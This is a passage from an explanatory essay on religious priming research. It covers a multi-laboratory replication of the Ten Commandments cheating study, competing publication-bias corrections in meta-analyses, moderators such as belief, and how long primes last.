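| Innsbruck, Austria | 7.02 | 5.91 | 1.11 (−0.30 to 2.52) |
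| Üsküdar, Turkey | 4.45 | 3.26 | 1.19 (0.01 to 2.37) |
| Main analysis, 19 laboratories | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |

The largest reduction in any laboratory was 0.37 grids, about a quarter of the original effect. Each laboratory had only about 35 to 85 students per group, so its individual result was uncertain. Even so, none of the 25 confidence intervals reaches the original effect of −1.45 grids.

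The results ranged from −0.37 to 1.19, which is about as much as samples of this size would vary if the true effect were the same everywhere. Verschuere and colleagues found no sign of real differences between laboratories. This makes it hard to defend the original finding by supposing that the commandments work only in some places. Religion was the most obvious possible source of such differences, so the researchers had asked students how religious they were and whether they believed in God, including a punishing one. In laboratories with more religious students, the commandments tended to do slightly worse at reducing claims, though this trend was not significant.

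Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the original researchers, Amir, Mazar and Ariely, responded by pointing to the replication's smaller testing groups and its participants' greater awareness of research on dishonesty. Both explanations are plausible. The original experiment tested its 229 students in a single session, while the new protocol required at least 50 in the room and asked laboratories to aim for 100. Students may cheat less if they feel less anonymous in a smaller group or if they have heard of experiments like this one.

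Participants in the replication seem to have cheated little, which would have left a reminder little cheating to prevent. In 2008, students who had listed books and could cheat claimed 1.16 more grids than those whose work the experimenters could check. In the replication the difference was only 0.15, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.34. This is the best argument in defence of the original study, and it makes the replication weaker evidence about people who are strongly tempted to cheat than one would expect from its 4,674 participants.

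But the argument doesn't restore the original effect. Among students who had listed the commandments, those who could cheat claimed 0.24 more grids than those who couldn't (0.03 to 0.44). The evidence of cheating was therefore clearer in the group given the moral reminder than in the other group, although cheating did not differ significantly between the two.

The amount of apparent cheating also depends on how researchers measure it. The 2008 study compared the scores reported by people who could cheat with the scores experimenters verified for the others. When Verschuere and colleagues made the same comparison using all 25 laboratories, the gap was 0.56 grids after the books task (0.35 to 0.77) and 0.83 after the commandments task (0.59 to 1.06). Some of this gap is probably not cheating, because students who handed in their grids also reported more correct answers than the experimenters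 could verify, perhaps because they had not always circled the numbers. If the gap is cheating, the commandments didn't reduce it even though there was plenty to reduce. Otherwise, some of the apparent cheating in the original study may also have come from comparing reported scores with verified ones.

Students' awareness of the research is harder to test because the researchers did not measure it. It probably differs between a business school in France and a psychology department in Florida, which should produce some variation in the results. The results varied no more than would be expected by chance, but if students everywhere had become more wary since 2008, comparing laboratories would not show it.

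### Replications of a different claim

Some failed replications that come up in this debate tested a different effect. In 2012 Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported that prompting people to think analytically made them less likely to believe in God. Sanchez and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2017, and neither could Camerer and colleagues in 2018, as part of a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The failures are a reason to be wary of subtle primes in general, but they are not evidence about whether religion makes people generous, because these experiments measured belief, whereas the dictator game studies used religion as the prime and measured generosity.

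In 2015, critics of religious priming called for large preregistered replications of its most influential studies. Verschuere and colleagues ran one with many independent teams and a protocol agreed in advance, but it tested an explicit prime and cheating. The preregistered evidence on hidden religious words and generosity is less independent, because Gomes and McCullough took part in all three of the experiments that Billingsley and colleagues pooled. Any mistake in their shared methods could have affected all three. The samples were far larger than those of 2007, and two of the experiments met the original authors' main objection, but replications by independent laboratories would make the result more secure.

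## Why did meta-analyses of the same studies disagree?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a single estimate. In the simplest version, researchers average the effect sizes and give more weight to the more precise studies:

average d = sum of (d / SE²) ÷ sum of (1 / SE²)

where SE is each study's standard error. A study with 200 people per group has an SE of about 0.1, so it counts four times as much as one with 50 per group, whose SE is about 0.2. Averaging shrinks random error, but it does nothing about publication bias.

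The dispute over religious priming was about how to correct for publication bias. Two teams analysed the same list of effect sizes, and the estimated effect of religious primes on behaviour was either modest or zero, depending on the correction.

### The case for an effect

Shariff and Norenzayan published their own meta-analysis with Aiyana Willard and Teresa Andersen in 2016. It had appeared online in 2015, so some replies to it are dated earlier than the paper. They collected published and unpublished experiments that compared a religious prime with a neutral one. Across 92 studies, the average effect was 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.46), which fell to 0.29 after a correction for publication bias.

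Those figures cover all outcomes. Only 25 of the studies measured prosocial behaviour, and for these the corrected estimate was 0.18. In the 2007 dictator game, an effect of that size would be about 40 cents, compared with the $2 or more that Shariff and Norenzayan first reported. So even their own summary implies that their first two experiments overstated the typical effect by a factor of four to six.

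The correction they used is called trim and fill. Researchers plot each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the small studies should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average. If the low side looks empty, the researchers remove the most extreme small studies from the high side until the plot is even, and recalculate the average. They then put the removed studies back and add an imaginary mirror image of each on the low side.

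Trim and fill works if the missing studies are the ones with the smallest effects. Critics objected that researchers usually shelve a result because it is not significant, and significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. With 25 people per group, a d of 0.5 is not significant, so the study may go unpublished even though its effect is larger than the published average. Trim and fill cannot restore such a study.

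The meta-analysis also included a p-curve. Simonsohn (2025), one of the method's inventors, writes in *P-curve works in practice* that its purpose is to rule out selective reporting as the only explanation for a set of significant results. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the prime did nothing. If the prime does nothing, p-values between 0 and 0.01 are as common as those between 0.04 and 0.05, but if it has an effect, the very low ones are more common.

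Researchers therefore discard every non-significant result, divide each remaining p-value by 0.05, and combine them:

Z = [Φ⁻¹(p₁ / 0.05) + … + Φ⁻¹(p_K / 0.05)] / √K

Here K is the number of significant results, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A Z below about −1.64 means that the p-values are lower than selective reporting of null effects would normally produce. Five results that each have p = 0.01 give a Z of −1.88 and pass the test, but five that each have p = 0.04 fail it.

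The religious priming studies passed the p-curve test, but that supports only the conclusion that at least one of them had a nonzero true effect. As Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, the test's null hypothesis is that every study had a true effect of zero. The 92 studies ranged from words flashed on a screen to experiments inside a church, so they could pass because a few strong primes worked, even if scrambled sentences had no effect.

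### The case against

Six psychologists re-analysed the data in 2015. Their main complaint was that larger studies had found smaller effects, and that those with high power had found effects close to zero. They calculated that a study testing only for an effect in the expected direction needs 766 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Only one study in the meta-analysis was that large, and it found no overall effect.

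They also noticed that many results had barely reached significance. In about a third of the studies, the lower end of the confidence interval fell between 0 and 0.1. The intervals were 0.92 wide on average, roughly what two groups of 36 people would give. With intervals that wide, it would be odd for so many to stop just above zero unless researchers had reported results selectively or kept collecting data until they reached significance.

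The critics also objected to the choice of studies. They found 14 more reports online, of which four supported religious priming, eight gave mixed results and two found no effect. Including them would probably have lowered the average, although several measured outcomes that have little to do with generosity, such as risk-taking or grip endurance. The choice of studies can matter. Morey and Davis-Stober describe two p-curves on power posing, the claim that expansive postures make people take more risks and change their hormone levels. The first covered 34 studies and found no good evidence for the effect, while the second added 21 more and found clear evidence.

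The critics also complained that Shariff and colleagues had not controlled for gender, education and social class. This objection is weaker, because the experimenters had assigned people to groups at random.

For their own estimate, the critics used a pair of regressions, the precision-effect test (PET) and the precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE):

PET: d = b₀ + b₁ × SE + error

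PEESE: d = b₀ + b₁ × SE² + error

The regression weights each study by 1/SE². The slope, b₁, measures how much larger the effects are in less precise studies. Researchers who use the method attribute this difference to publication bias, since small studies need large effects to reach significance. The intercept, b₀, is the effect that the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero. Such a study would be infinitely large, so it could not have been published because of a chance result. By convention, researchers report the PEESE intercept if the PET intercept is significantly different from zero, and the PET intercept otherwise.

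| Studies | PET intercept, b₀ (95% interval) | PET slope, b₁ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | −0.002 (−0.118 to 0.114) | 1.98 (1.30 to 2.55) |
| 25 on prosocial behaviour | −0.169 (−0.406 to 0.067) | 2.38 (0.88 to 3.88) |

Neither intercept was significant, so by the usual rule the corrected estimate was zero for all outcomes combined and slightly negative for prosocial outcomes. On this reading, publication bias explains the whole effect.

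A result becomes significant when d is about 1.96 times its standard error (SE), and the line fitted to all 92 studies is suspiciously close to that threshold, at almost exactly d = 1.98 × SE. Whatever the size of the study, the typical effect was about as large as it had to be to reach significance. If religious primes had one true effect and journals printed every result, the line would be flat.

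### A Bayesian correction of the same numbers

The critics then tried a second method, Bayesian bias correction, and got the opposite answer. This method begins with explicit models of how results reach print. Suppose the true effect is δ, and journals publish a result with a probability w that depends on its p-value. Then the probability of seeing a published effect of d is

f(d | δ, SE) = w(p) × φ((d − δ) / SE) / A

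where φ is the standard normal curve, as before, and A is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If w is the same for every p-value, there is no bias. If w drops when p passes 0.05, the model expects a shortage of non-significant results and adjusts its estimate of δ accordingly.

Since nobody knows the true w, the critics considered four possible processes, each with and without a real effect, which makes eight models. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each model after seeing the data:

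P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

The final estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities. Before seeing the data, the critics gave a 50 per cent chance to an effect of exactly zero. They spread the other 50 per cent over a normal curve centred on zero, so that, if there was an effect, it had an even chance of falling between −0.45 and 0.45.

The data shifted almost all of the probability away from zero to around 0.3. The best model assumed that the effect is real and that journals publish non-significant results less often, but do publish some. For the 25 prosocial studies, the method again gave very strong evidence of an effect, but hardly any evidence of publication bias. The critics wrote that all the methods agreed that publication bias was present, which is true of the full set of studies but does not fit the result for the prosocial studies.

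The six researchers deserve some credit for reporting the Bayesian result, which was less convenient for sceptics than the PET result. Two of them had developed the Bayesian method, and most of the six preferred it to PET. Even so, they concluded that statistical corrections could not settle whether religious priming was real.

### Six invented studies

A small example shows how such a disagreement can arise. The studies in this table are invented.

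| Invented study | People per group | SE | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| B | 200 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| C | 200 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| D | 50 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| E | 50 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| F | 50 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.002 |

The weighted average is 0.34. The studies come in only two sizes, so the PET line passes through the average effect for each size, 0.28 at a standard error of 0.1 and 0.56 at a standard error of 0.2. Halving the standard error halves the effect, so the line's intercept is zero. PEESE uses the squared standard errors, 0.01 and 0.04, and its line through the same two averages has an intercept of 0.19. But the PET intercept is not significant, so the rule is to ignore PEESE and report the PET estimate of zero.

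A simple version of the selection model assumes that all six studies have the same true effect and that journals never print a non-significant result. Under those assumptions, a true effect of about 0.24 makes these six results most probable. With that effect, the published large studies would average 0.29 and the published small ones 0.51, fairly close to the 0.28 and 0.56 in the table. A p-curve also supports an effect. Its Z is −3.05, so if all six true effects were zero, selective publication would produce p-values this low only about once in 900 attempts.

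The table doesn't show how the results came about, so we can't tell from it which estimate is right. Perhaps the true effect is 0.24 and the rest is publication bias, in which case PET has overcorrected.

Or perhaps journals published every study, and the small studies used stronger primes. A team that wants 80 per cent power needs a sample large enough to make the expected effect 2.8 times the standard error. Both averages in the table fit that pattern exactly, so researchers who knew in advance how strong their primes were could have produced these results without any bias. The true effects would then be 0.28 and 0.56, and both corrections would be removing some of the real effect.

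The prime may also have no effect. The experimenters may have known what was supposed to happen and unintentionally encouraged it, as in Doyen and colleagues' walking study, which might be easier in a small face-to-face experiment than in a large one. PET would then be right about the prime, while the selection model and the p-curve would be wrong because both would count the experimenters' influence as a genuine effect.

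With only six studies, chance also matters. The 95 per cent interval around PET's estimate of zero runs from about −0.32 to 0.32, which includes the selection model's estimate of 0.24, so the data hardly distinguish between the two estimates.

### When the corrections fail

PET and PEESE make opposite errors, which is why researchers use them together. Suppose journals print only significant results in the expected direction, and half the studies have a standard error of 0.1 and half 0.2. We can then calculate the average published effect and the two intercepts from the formula for overstatement in small studies.

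| True effect | Average published d, SE 0.1 | Average published d, SE 0.2 | PET estimate | PEESE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

When there is no effect, the published results are exactly proportional to the standard error, so PET's straight line correctly gives an estimate of zero, while PEESE gives an estimate above zero. When the true effect is 0.4, nearly all the large studies are significant, so publication bias barely affects them. The relation between effect and standard error is then a curve that starts flat and steepens as the standard error grows. PEESE fits this curve reasonably well, but PET's estimate is too low. Researchers conventionally choose between the two methods by testing whether the PET intercept is significant. If there are too few studies to detect a modest effect, the intercept will not be significant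 and they will report PET's low estimate.

Small samples throughout a literature make this worse. If no study has a standard error below 0.2, the intercept is a guess about studies far more precise than any that researchers have run. The formula for the standard error also includes the effect size. With 25 people per group, the standard error is 0.28 when d is zero and 0.30 when d is 1.07. Larger effects therefore have slightly larger standard errors even if researchers have reported every result, and PET treats that relationship as bias.

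The prosocial estimate shows signs of these problems. No theory in the debate predicts that religious words make people less prosocial by 0.17 standard deviations, and the interval around that figure is almost half a standard deviation wide, so the estimate is better read as a failure to find an effect than as a measurement of a negative one.

Bayesian bias correction, at least in its 2015 version, has a different weakness. It assumes that all the studies share one true effect, which the critics said might be an especially serious limitation here. If half the studies had a true effect of 0.6 and the other half had none, the model would rule out zero and give an estimate somewhere in between, which would be wrong for every study. Very strong evidence against the hypothesis that priming has no effect in any study is therefore compatible with priming having no effect in the dictator game.

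Differences between studies can also make p-curve overestimate power. Replication Index's *is z curve just another p curve* (2026) cites the Reproducibility Project, which repeated a large set of published psychology studies. From the original results, p-curve predicted that 91 per cent of the replications would succeed, but only 36 per cent did. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) adds that p-curve excludes non-significant results even when researchers have them, so it cannot show directly whether such results are missing. In religious priming, this excludes some of the most informative studies.

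Morey and Davis-Stober go further and advise against using p-curve's tests at all. They object, among other things, that a stronger result in one study can weaken the overall evidence for an effect, because p-curve excludes a p-value of 0.054 but counts one of 0.049 against an effect. Simonsohn accepts that this can happen but thinks it rarely matters. When he simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001, the overall evidence moved the wrong way in at most 2.8 per cent of cases. He also attributes the errors in p-curve's power estimates to a few studies with extremely high power rather than to ordinary variation.

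Simonsohn may well be right that p-curve usually does the limited job he built it for. But when Morey and Davis-Stober checked 186 papers that cited the current version, they found that 84 per cent of the p-curves in them passed, meaning that the tests indicated an effect. Passing therefore doesn't set a literature apart from most others, and some literatures that pass presumably exaggerate their effects a great deal.

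### The defenders' reply

Willard, Shariff and Norenzayan replied in 2016, questioning the reliability of PET. They cited *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect* (Inzlicht, Gervais and Berkman, 2015), which came from a very similar dispute about ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A team that included McCullough, who had helped to repeat the dictator game experiment, had applied bias corrections to studies of ego depletion. Inzlicht and colleagues answered that such corrections could not establish whether the effect differed from zero.

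The reply makes a fair point about PET. Religious priming studies differ in their primes, their outcomes and the beliefs of their participants, and the 2016 meta-analysis found larger effects among believers. If true effects differ and the studies with stronger primes had smaller samples, the difference will look like bias in a PET analysis.

But the argument also weakens the defenders' own case, because trim and fill is also a bias correction and performs poorly under the same conditions. If no correction can show that the effect is zero, none can show that it is 0.29 or 0.18 either. The defenders would need a reason to think their preferred method is less distorted, and a significant p-curve is not one, because it does not estimate the average effect.

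These corrections also deal only with missing studies, but some biases operate within the studies that remain. A researcher may drop awkward participants, report only the measure that worked, or treat the primed group a little differently. The critics therefore asked for large preregistered replications, preferably by many laboratories and with the original authors taking part. They wanted these to cover believers and non-believers, explicit and implicit primes, and religious and secular countries.

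Preregistered experiments also provide a check on the corrections, because studies that are published whatever the outcome should find, on average, the effect that a good correction predicts. The three preregistered experiments on the word puzzle and the dictator game had a pooled effect of −0.07, which is closer to PET's estimate than to trim and fill's 0.18 or the Bayesian 0.3. They tested only one prime and one task, so they do not prove that PET was right about the other studies, but they do suggest that the other two corrections overestimated the effect for the best-known experiment in the field.

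### Averaging the corrections

Statisticians have since tried to avoid choosing between methods by combining them. The critics had averaged over eight models that all assumed a single true effect. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, a later method, covers many more possibilities. The version in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) has 36 models, one for each combination of whether the effect is zero, whether the true effect differs between studies, and which of nine accounts of publication bias applies. The nine accounts are no bias, six selection models based on p-values, PET, and PEESE.

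*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) explains that each model's weight depends on how well it predicts the data. If results bunch just above the significance threshold, the selection models gain weight. If effects rise smoothly as studies get smaller, PET and PEESE gain weight. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that this averaging has less bias and less overall error than PET-PEESE, and less overall error than selection models.

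Without a correction for publication bias, the published experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, provide overwhelming evidence that it exists. After averaging over the 36 models, *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* finds that most of this evidence disappears. The Bayes factor for an effect stays close to 1 or below it, so the data give little or no support for an effect. A large collection of positive studies can therefore look conclusive even when very few scientists would accept the claim.

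This approach would remove two faults of the 2015 re-analysis of religious priming. Researchers would no longer have to choose between PET and a selection model before knowing which fits better, or assume that a church, a psalm and a scrambled sentence all have the same effect. The approach would not remove the biases inside individual studies. If every model in the set includes the effect of an experimenter's unintended cue in its estimate of the priming effect, their average will include it too.

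There is also a case for reporting a range of estimates instead of a single corrected figure. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* describes a 2016 simulation study whose conclusion was that researchers should use selection models to see how their estimates change under different degrees of bias. On the religious priming data, that exercise would give a range from about zero to 0.3.

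### Does priming in general work?

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered a much larger literature, combining 862 effects from 351 studies in which people came across a prime incidentally and researchers then measured their behaviour. The average effect was 0.37, and it changed little after several corrections for publication bias.

Dai and colleagues compared primes that name a behaviour with primes that don't. A behavioural prime, such as the word "help" or "achieve", can directly guide what a person does in the next task. A non-behavioural prime, such as "church" or a picture of banknotes, can only call up ideas that the person associates with a behaviour. They classed God as non-behavioural and used the 2007 dictator game as an example. The two kinds of prime had similar average effects, but when a behaviour was made less attractive, only the behavioural primes lost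 some of their effect. This suggests that the response to "help" depends more on people's goals than the response to "church" does.

If the average is sound, it is evidence that incidental primes can affect behaviour, which makes an effect of religious words somewhat more plausible than if every kind of priming had failed. The average also fits the ideomotor account, since Dai and colleagues attribute both kinds of effect to associations between ideas and acts.

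The average provides much less information about religion and generosity. The non-behavioural category mixes God with money, sex, national flags and ethnic stereotypes, and the outcomes in this literature include solving anagrams and eating as well as helping others. The average could be 0.37 even if religious words had no effect on giving. The 2016 meta-analysis found a similar average of 0.40, but this is not independent confirmation because the two reviews draw on overlapping literatures. Dai and colleagues' table of earlier reviews also lists the 0.40 as an effect on prosocial behaviour, although that figure covers all outcomes.

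The same table shows that a meta-analysis can find a large average effect even when the more reliable studies do not. A meta-analysis of money priming combined 246 effects and found an average of 0.31. Published and unpublished studies each showed a significant effect, but the preregistered studies did not.

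## Do the effects depend on who is primed, with what, and how recently?

A prime could fail on average and still work on some people. If religious words make believers more generous but don't affect atheists, a study that mixes the two will find a diluted effect, and a study with many atheists may find none. Psychologists call belief a moderator in this case, a variable that changes the size of an effect. Defenders of religious priming have relied heavily on moderators, and have some good theoretical reasons to, but researchers can also explain away almost any failed replication by proposing a moderator.

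### Believers and non-believers

In their 2016 meta-analysis, Shariff and his colleagues found that religious primes reliably affected religious participants but not non-religious ones. This fits the watcher explanation better than the ideomotor one.

But an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both. Suppose the effect is 0.3 among believers, with a standard error of 0.1, and 0.1 among non-believers, with a standard error of 0.15. Only the first is significant, yet the difference between them is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.18, which chance could easily produce. Researchers have to test the difference itself:

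(primed believers − control believers) − (primed non-believers − control non-believers)

Testing whether priming affects believers differently from everyone else requires four groups, one primed and one unprimed for each kind of person. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two priming effects is about 2/√n standard deviations. A study needs about 200 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two groups. It needs about 780 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between an effect of 0.4 among believers and zero among everyone else. The second experiment of 2007 had 50 people in its religious and neutral groups combined.

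In the preregistered experiments of Billingsley and colleagues, the word puzzle failed even among religious participants, so dilution of the average effect by atheists can't explain that failure either.

Open reminders have worked better with believers. In three experiments with 2,347 people, White and colleagues asked participants to think about karma or God before dividing money. Thinking about karma increased giving among people who believed in it, whether they were Hindus, Buddhists, Christians or Americans with no religion, and thinking about God increased giving among people who believed in God. The effect therefore seems to depend on believing in karma or God rather than on belonging to a religion. The reminders moved selfish offers towards an even split but did not change fair offers, which fits the original authors' argument that a prime can only help where there is selfishness to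 reduce. The researchers also expected people who saw karma or God as punishing to give more, but these people did not. Researchers have not found an effect of karma in every population they have tested.

A team that included Shariff and Norenzayan ran the largest test of an explicit prime. *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups* (Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues, 2023) reports their eight preregistered experiments with 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the United States, Fiji, Israel and the West Bank. In Fiji and the West Bank, interviewers went from house to house and gave each participant an envelope of coins to divide between two smaller envelopes. The participant sealed both and returned the one meant for another person. In the early rounds, the interviewer asked participants to think carefully before choosing, and in the later rounds, to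 think about what God would want them to do.

Participants gave an average of 37.4 per cent of the money in the early rounds and 41.6 per cent in the later ones, an increase of 4.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.6 to 4.8). Out of $10, that increase would be 42 cents, compared with an increase of $2 or more in the 2007 experiments.

Such a small effect is detectable partly because everyone made both decisions. If r is the correlation between a person's two gifts, this design needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many people as one with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, 100 people provide as much precision as 667 split equally between a primed and an unprimed group. But each participant sees the request both with and without God in it, and so can work out what the experimenter is comparing.

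The rounds about God also always came last, so people may have given more simply because someone had asked them again. Pasek and colleagues reply that earlier experiments with similar designs had found that order did not explain the effect, and that the increase appeared only among believers in the one experiment for which they report a comparison. That comparison is good evidence against mere repetition but weaker evidence against demand characteristics, since a request to think about God gives an atheist much less of a hint about what to do.

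The wording of the request made a large difference. In the sixth experiment, 1,850 American evangelicals were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Telling them to "think about God" raised giving by 4.2 points (2.6 to 5.9), while asking what God would want them to do raised it by 9.1 (7.5 to 10.8). Both increases are significant, but the second request is close to an instruction, because believers were asked to consult a moral authority about the decision they were making, and presumably few thought God wanted them to keep the money.

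These evangelicals also account for much of the overall result. If about half of them received each version, their average increase was 6.7 points, and everyone else's must have been only about 2.6 to produce the pooled figure of 4.2.

So belief does seem to matter when the reminder is explicit. This is less surprising than the 2007 claim, because believers already think that God approves of generosity, and asking them to think about God may just remind them of a standard they accept. Pasek and colleagues favour a similar explanation, which relies on the norms that believers attribute to God and doesn't require anybody to feel watched.

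### God, religion, forgiveness and prejudice

The 2007 word puzzle mixed "God" with other religious words, but Preston and Ritter (2013) argued in *Different Effects of Religion and God on Prosociality* that "God" and "religion" have different effects. In their view, "religion" brings to mind the people one worships with, whereas "God" brings to mind a moral judge who cares about everyone.

They first asked 88 people recruited around the University of Illinois to imagine that two families, the Ziffs and the Zoggs, needed help moving house, and that they had time to help only one. Only the Ziffs were joining the participant's religious organisation. Seventy per cent thought their religious leader would want them to help the Ziffs, and 70 per cent thought God would want them to help the Zoggs. About a quarter had no religious affiliation, so some of them were presumably guessing what a religious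 leader would want.

This study recorded opinions about God's wishes, not behaviour. Preston and Ritter then ran two priming experiments. In one, participants divided money among victims of swine flu. In the other, the researchers flashed words too briefly for participants to notice, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Preston and Ritter reported that "religion" primes increased help for members of the participant's own religious group, while "God" primes increased help for outsiders.

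Pasek and colleagues, who list this work among earlier studies with small samples, confirmed only part of it. Thinking about God increased gifts to outsiders, but it increased gifts to people of the participant's own religion by about as much (the difference was 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.9). Participants still favoured their own group, by about the same amount as before the reminder. Among the evangelicals, gifts to atheists rose more (8.4 points) than gifts to Muslims (4.6), even though Muslims also believe in God.

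Giving money away is also a narrow test of how people treat outsiders. *In their God we trust* (2025), which reports three experiments on trust between religious groups, points out that generosity may not lead to cooperation if people believe the other group's religion makes its members hostile.

Amber DeBono and colleagues (2016), in *Forgive Us Our Trespasses*, reported that priming people with a forgiving God increased unethical behaviour, while priming them with a punishing God did not. This is probably because people who expect to be forgiven think they have less to lose by doing wrong. Passages about mercy and judgement are equally religious, so on this evidence a researcher who reports only an effect of "scripture" has left out an important detail, the kind of passage used. But the idea that punishment is what matters has found little support elsewhere. Neither White and colleagues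 nor Billingsley and colleagues found a link between punitiveness and generosity.

*When a Good God Makes Bad People* (Jackson and Gray, 2019) cites an experiment in which believers were more likely to blast another person with noise after reading a Bible passage that endorsed aggression. Preston and Ritter describe another in which Israelis expressed more support for suicide attacks against Palestinians after answering a question about how often they went to synagogue. A question about how often they prayed had no such effect.

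Three psychologists at the University of Rochester combined 44 religious priming experiments, with 11,330 participants, that measured negative attitudes or behaviour towards groups such as Muslims, atheists and gay people. The primes increased prejudice slightly, with an average correlation of 0.06 (0.03 to 0.08), or a d of about 0.12. The correlation was larger for LGBT people (0.12) and atheists (0.09), the only two groups with enough data for a separate estimate.

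This result deserves the same suspicion as the one for generosity. The average correlation was 0.09 in the 26 published studies and 0.02, not significantly different from zero, in the 18 unpublished ones. A reader who rejects the early dictator games because of publication bias can't cite these experiments as proof that religion makes people bigoted. Some evidence also points in the other direction. *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups* (Smith, Pasek and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,323 American Christians and Israeli Jews. In most of them, participants rated how human various groups were, once from their own point of view and once as they thought God would rate the groups or want them rated.

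We would expect such mixed results if a prime brings to mind whatever a person associates with it. *Past its prime?* criticises the theoretical ambiguity about what different primes contain. This ambiguity makes the average effect of "religious priming" hard to interpret, because the average depends on how many researchers happened to choose God, a church or a verse about vengeance.

### How quickly does a reminder fade?

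Almost all these experiments measured behaviour within minutes of the prime. Pasek and colleagues put the God rounds last because they suspected that the effect of thinking about God would last at least until the next round and distort their measure of ordinary giving. With this fixed order, they could not test whether the effect lasted. Randomly assigning half the participants to think about God first would have let them see whether the later, ordinary rounds remained more generous.

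The best clues about timing come from everyday reminders that start and stop. Erik Duhaime (2015), in *Is the Call to Prayer a Call to Cooperate?*, gave shopkeepers in Marrakech the chance to donate to charity. They were more generous when they could hear the Islamic call to prayer than when they could not.

The call sounds five times a day, so the shopkeepers in the comparison group had heard it too, only less recently. This gives a rough idea of how fast the effect must fade. Suppose it halves every h hours, so that after t hours the share remaining is

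2^(−t/h)

and suppose the comparison group last heard the call two hours earlier. If the effect halves every 20 minutes, less than 2 per cent of it is left by then, and the experiment will detect almost all of it. If it halves every ten hours, 87 per cent is left, both groups are nearly equally primed, and the difference between them will be only 13 per cent of the true effect. A clear difference therefore suggests that most of the effect disappears within a few hours, or else that the effect is implausibly large.

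However, the call was still sounding when the primed shopkeepers made their choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts after the reminder ends. The time of day may also have affected their choices, because experimenters can't randomize when a mosque calls people to prayer.

Mark Aveyard avoided this last problem by using a recording. In *A Call to Honesty* (2014), he gave Muslim students in the Middle East a test on which they could cheat. Unscrambling religious sentences did not make them more honest, but hearing the call to prayer did. Perhaps the call is a stronger prime because Muslims are used to hearing it as a summons to act. Students may also have found it easier to guess the purpose of the recording. Either way, the experiment suggests that a familiar, audible reminder has an effect while it is fresh.

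Deepak Malhotra's *(When) Are Religious People Nicer?* (2010) looked at differences across the week among bidders in online charity auctions who had received an appeal to keep bidding. On Sundays, when they attended worship, religious bidders were more likely than others to respond to an appeal that mentioned charity. On other days, the two groups responded about equally. The Sunday difference disappeared when the appeal stressed competition instead, so religious people did not simply have more time for auctions on Sundays.

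If Malhotra's interpretation is right, a whole church service stops affecting charitable bidding before the next service, even though it is a much stronger prime than ten scrambled sentences. But he could not randomly assign people to religions or to church attendance, and the finding depends on a combination of religiosity, day of the week and type of appeal. Detecting an effect that depends on such a combination requires a very large sample, for the reason given earlier. Comparing Sunday with the rest of the week also cannot show whether the effect lasted until Sunday evening or until Tuesday.

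None of this work measured the effect of the same randomly assigned prime after several different delays. One reason may be the number of people needed. Suppose a prime has an effect of 0.2 immediately and 0.1 the next day. A team would need more than 12,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that decline, with about 3,100 in each of four groups (primed or not, tested immediately or a day later). Testing only whether any effect remained the next day would take fewer people, but ruling out a small effect would still take thousands.

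### What religious people do without a reminder

The Sunday bidders also illustrate the difference between being religious and having religion in mind. A lot of the evidence that religion makes people good, including much of what Drexel cites, is about religious people. Even in that evidence, whether religious people behave better depends on how researchers measure goodness.

John Michael Kelly, Stephanie Kramer and Azim Shariff (2024), in *Religiosity Predicts Prosociality, Especially When Measured by Self-Report*, combined decades of research on whether religious people are more prosocial. People who were more religious described themselves as more helpful and generous, but the relationship was weaker when researchers observed their behaviour. Norenzayan and Shariff (2008) drew a similar contrast in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality*. Surveys linked religiosity to good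 deeds, but in experiments the link appeared mainly when a person's reputation was at stake.

Religious people may exaggerate their virtues because their communities value virtue so highly, or the experiments may miss much of the good they do, or both. A dictator game with a stranger can't measure years of visiting the sick, for example. The gap between self-reports and behaviour at least shows that answers to a questionnaire about compassion are a poor guide to how someone will divide money.

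Even if religious people are more generous, it doesn't follow that a religious prime makes anyone more generous. A committed believer may have spent decades attending services, giving regularly, raising children in the faith and caring what other members of the congregation think. A prime only changes what someone is thinking about for a few minutes. That could have a large effect, a small one or none, however strongly lifelong commitment correlates with generosity.

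Religious primes and religious belief can also have different effects. Jackson and Gray asked when believers might behave worse than other people. They thought that someone who finds a wallet may see it as a gift from God, while a pickpocket could hardly see a stolen one that way. In the last three of their 13 studies, participants played a game in which they could profit from an unfair division of money by leaving an envelope unopened. Religious primes had no effect, but people who reported stronger religious belief were slightly more likely to take the profit. In this case, neither effect would have been a good guide to the other.

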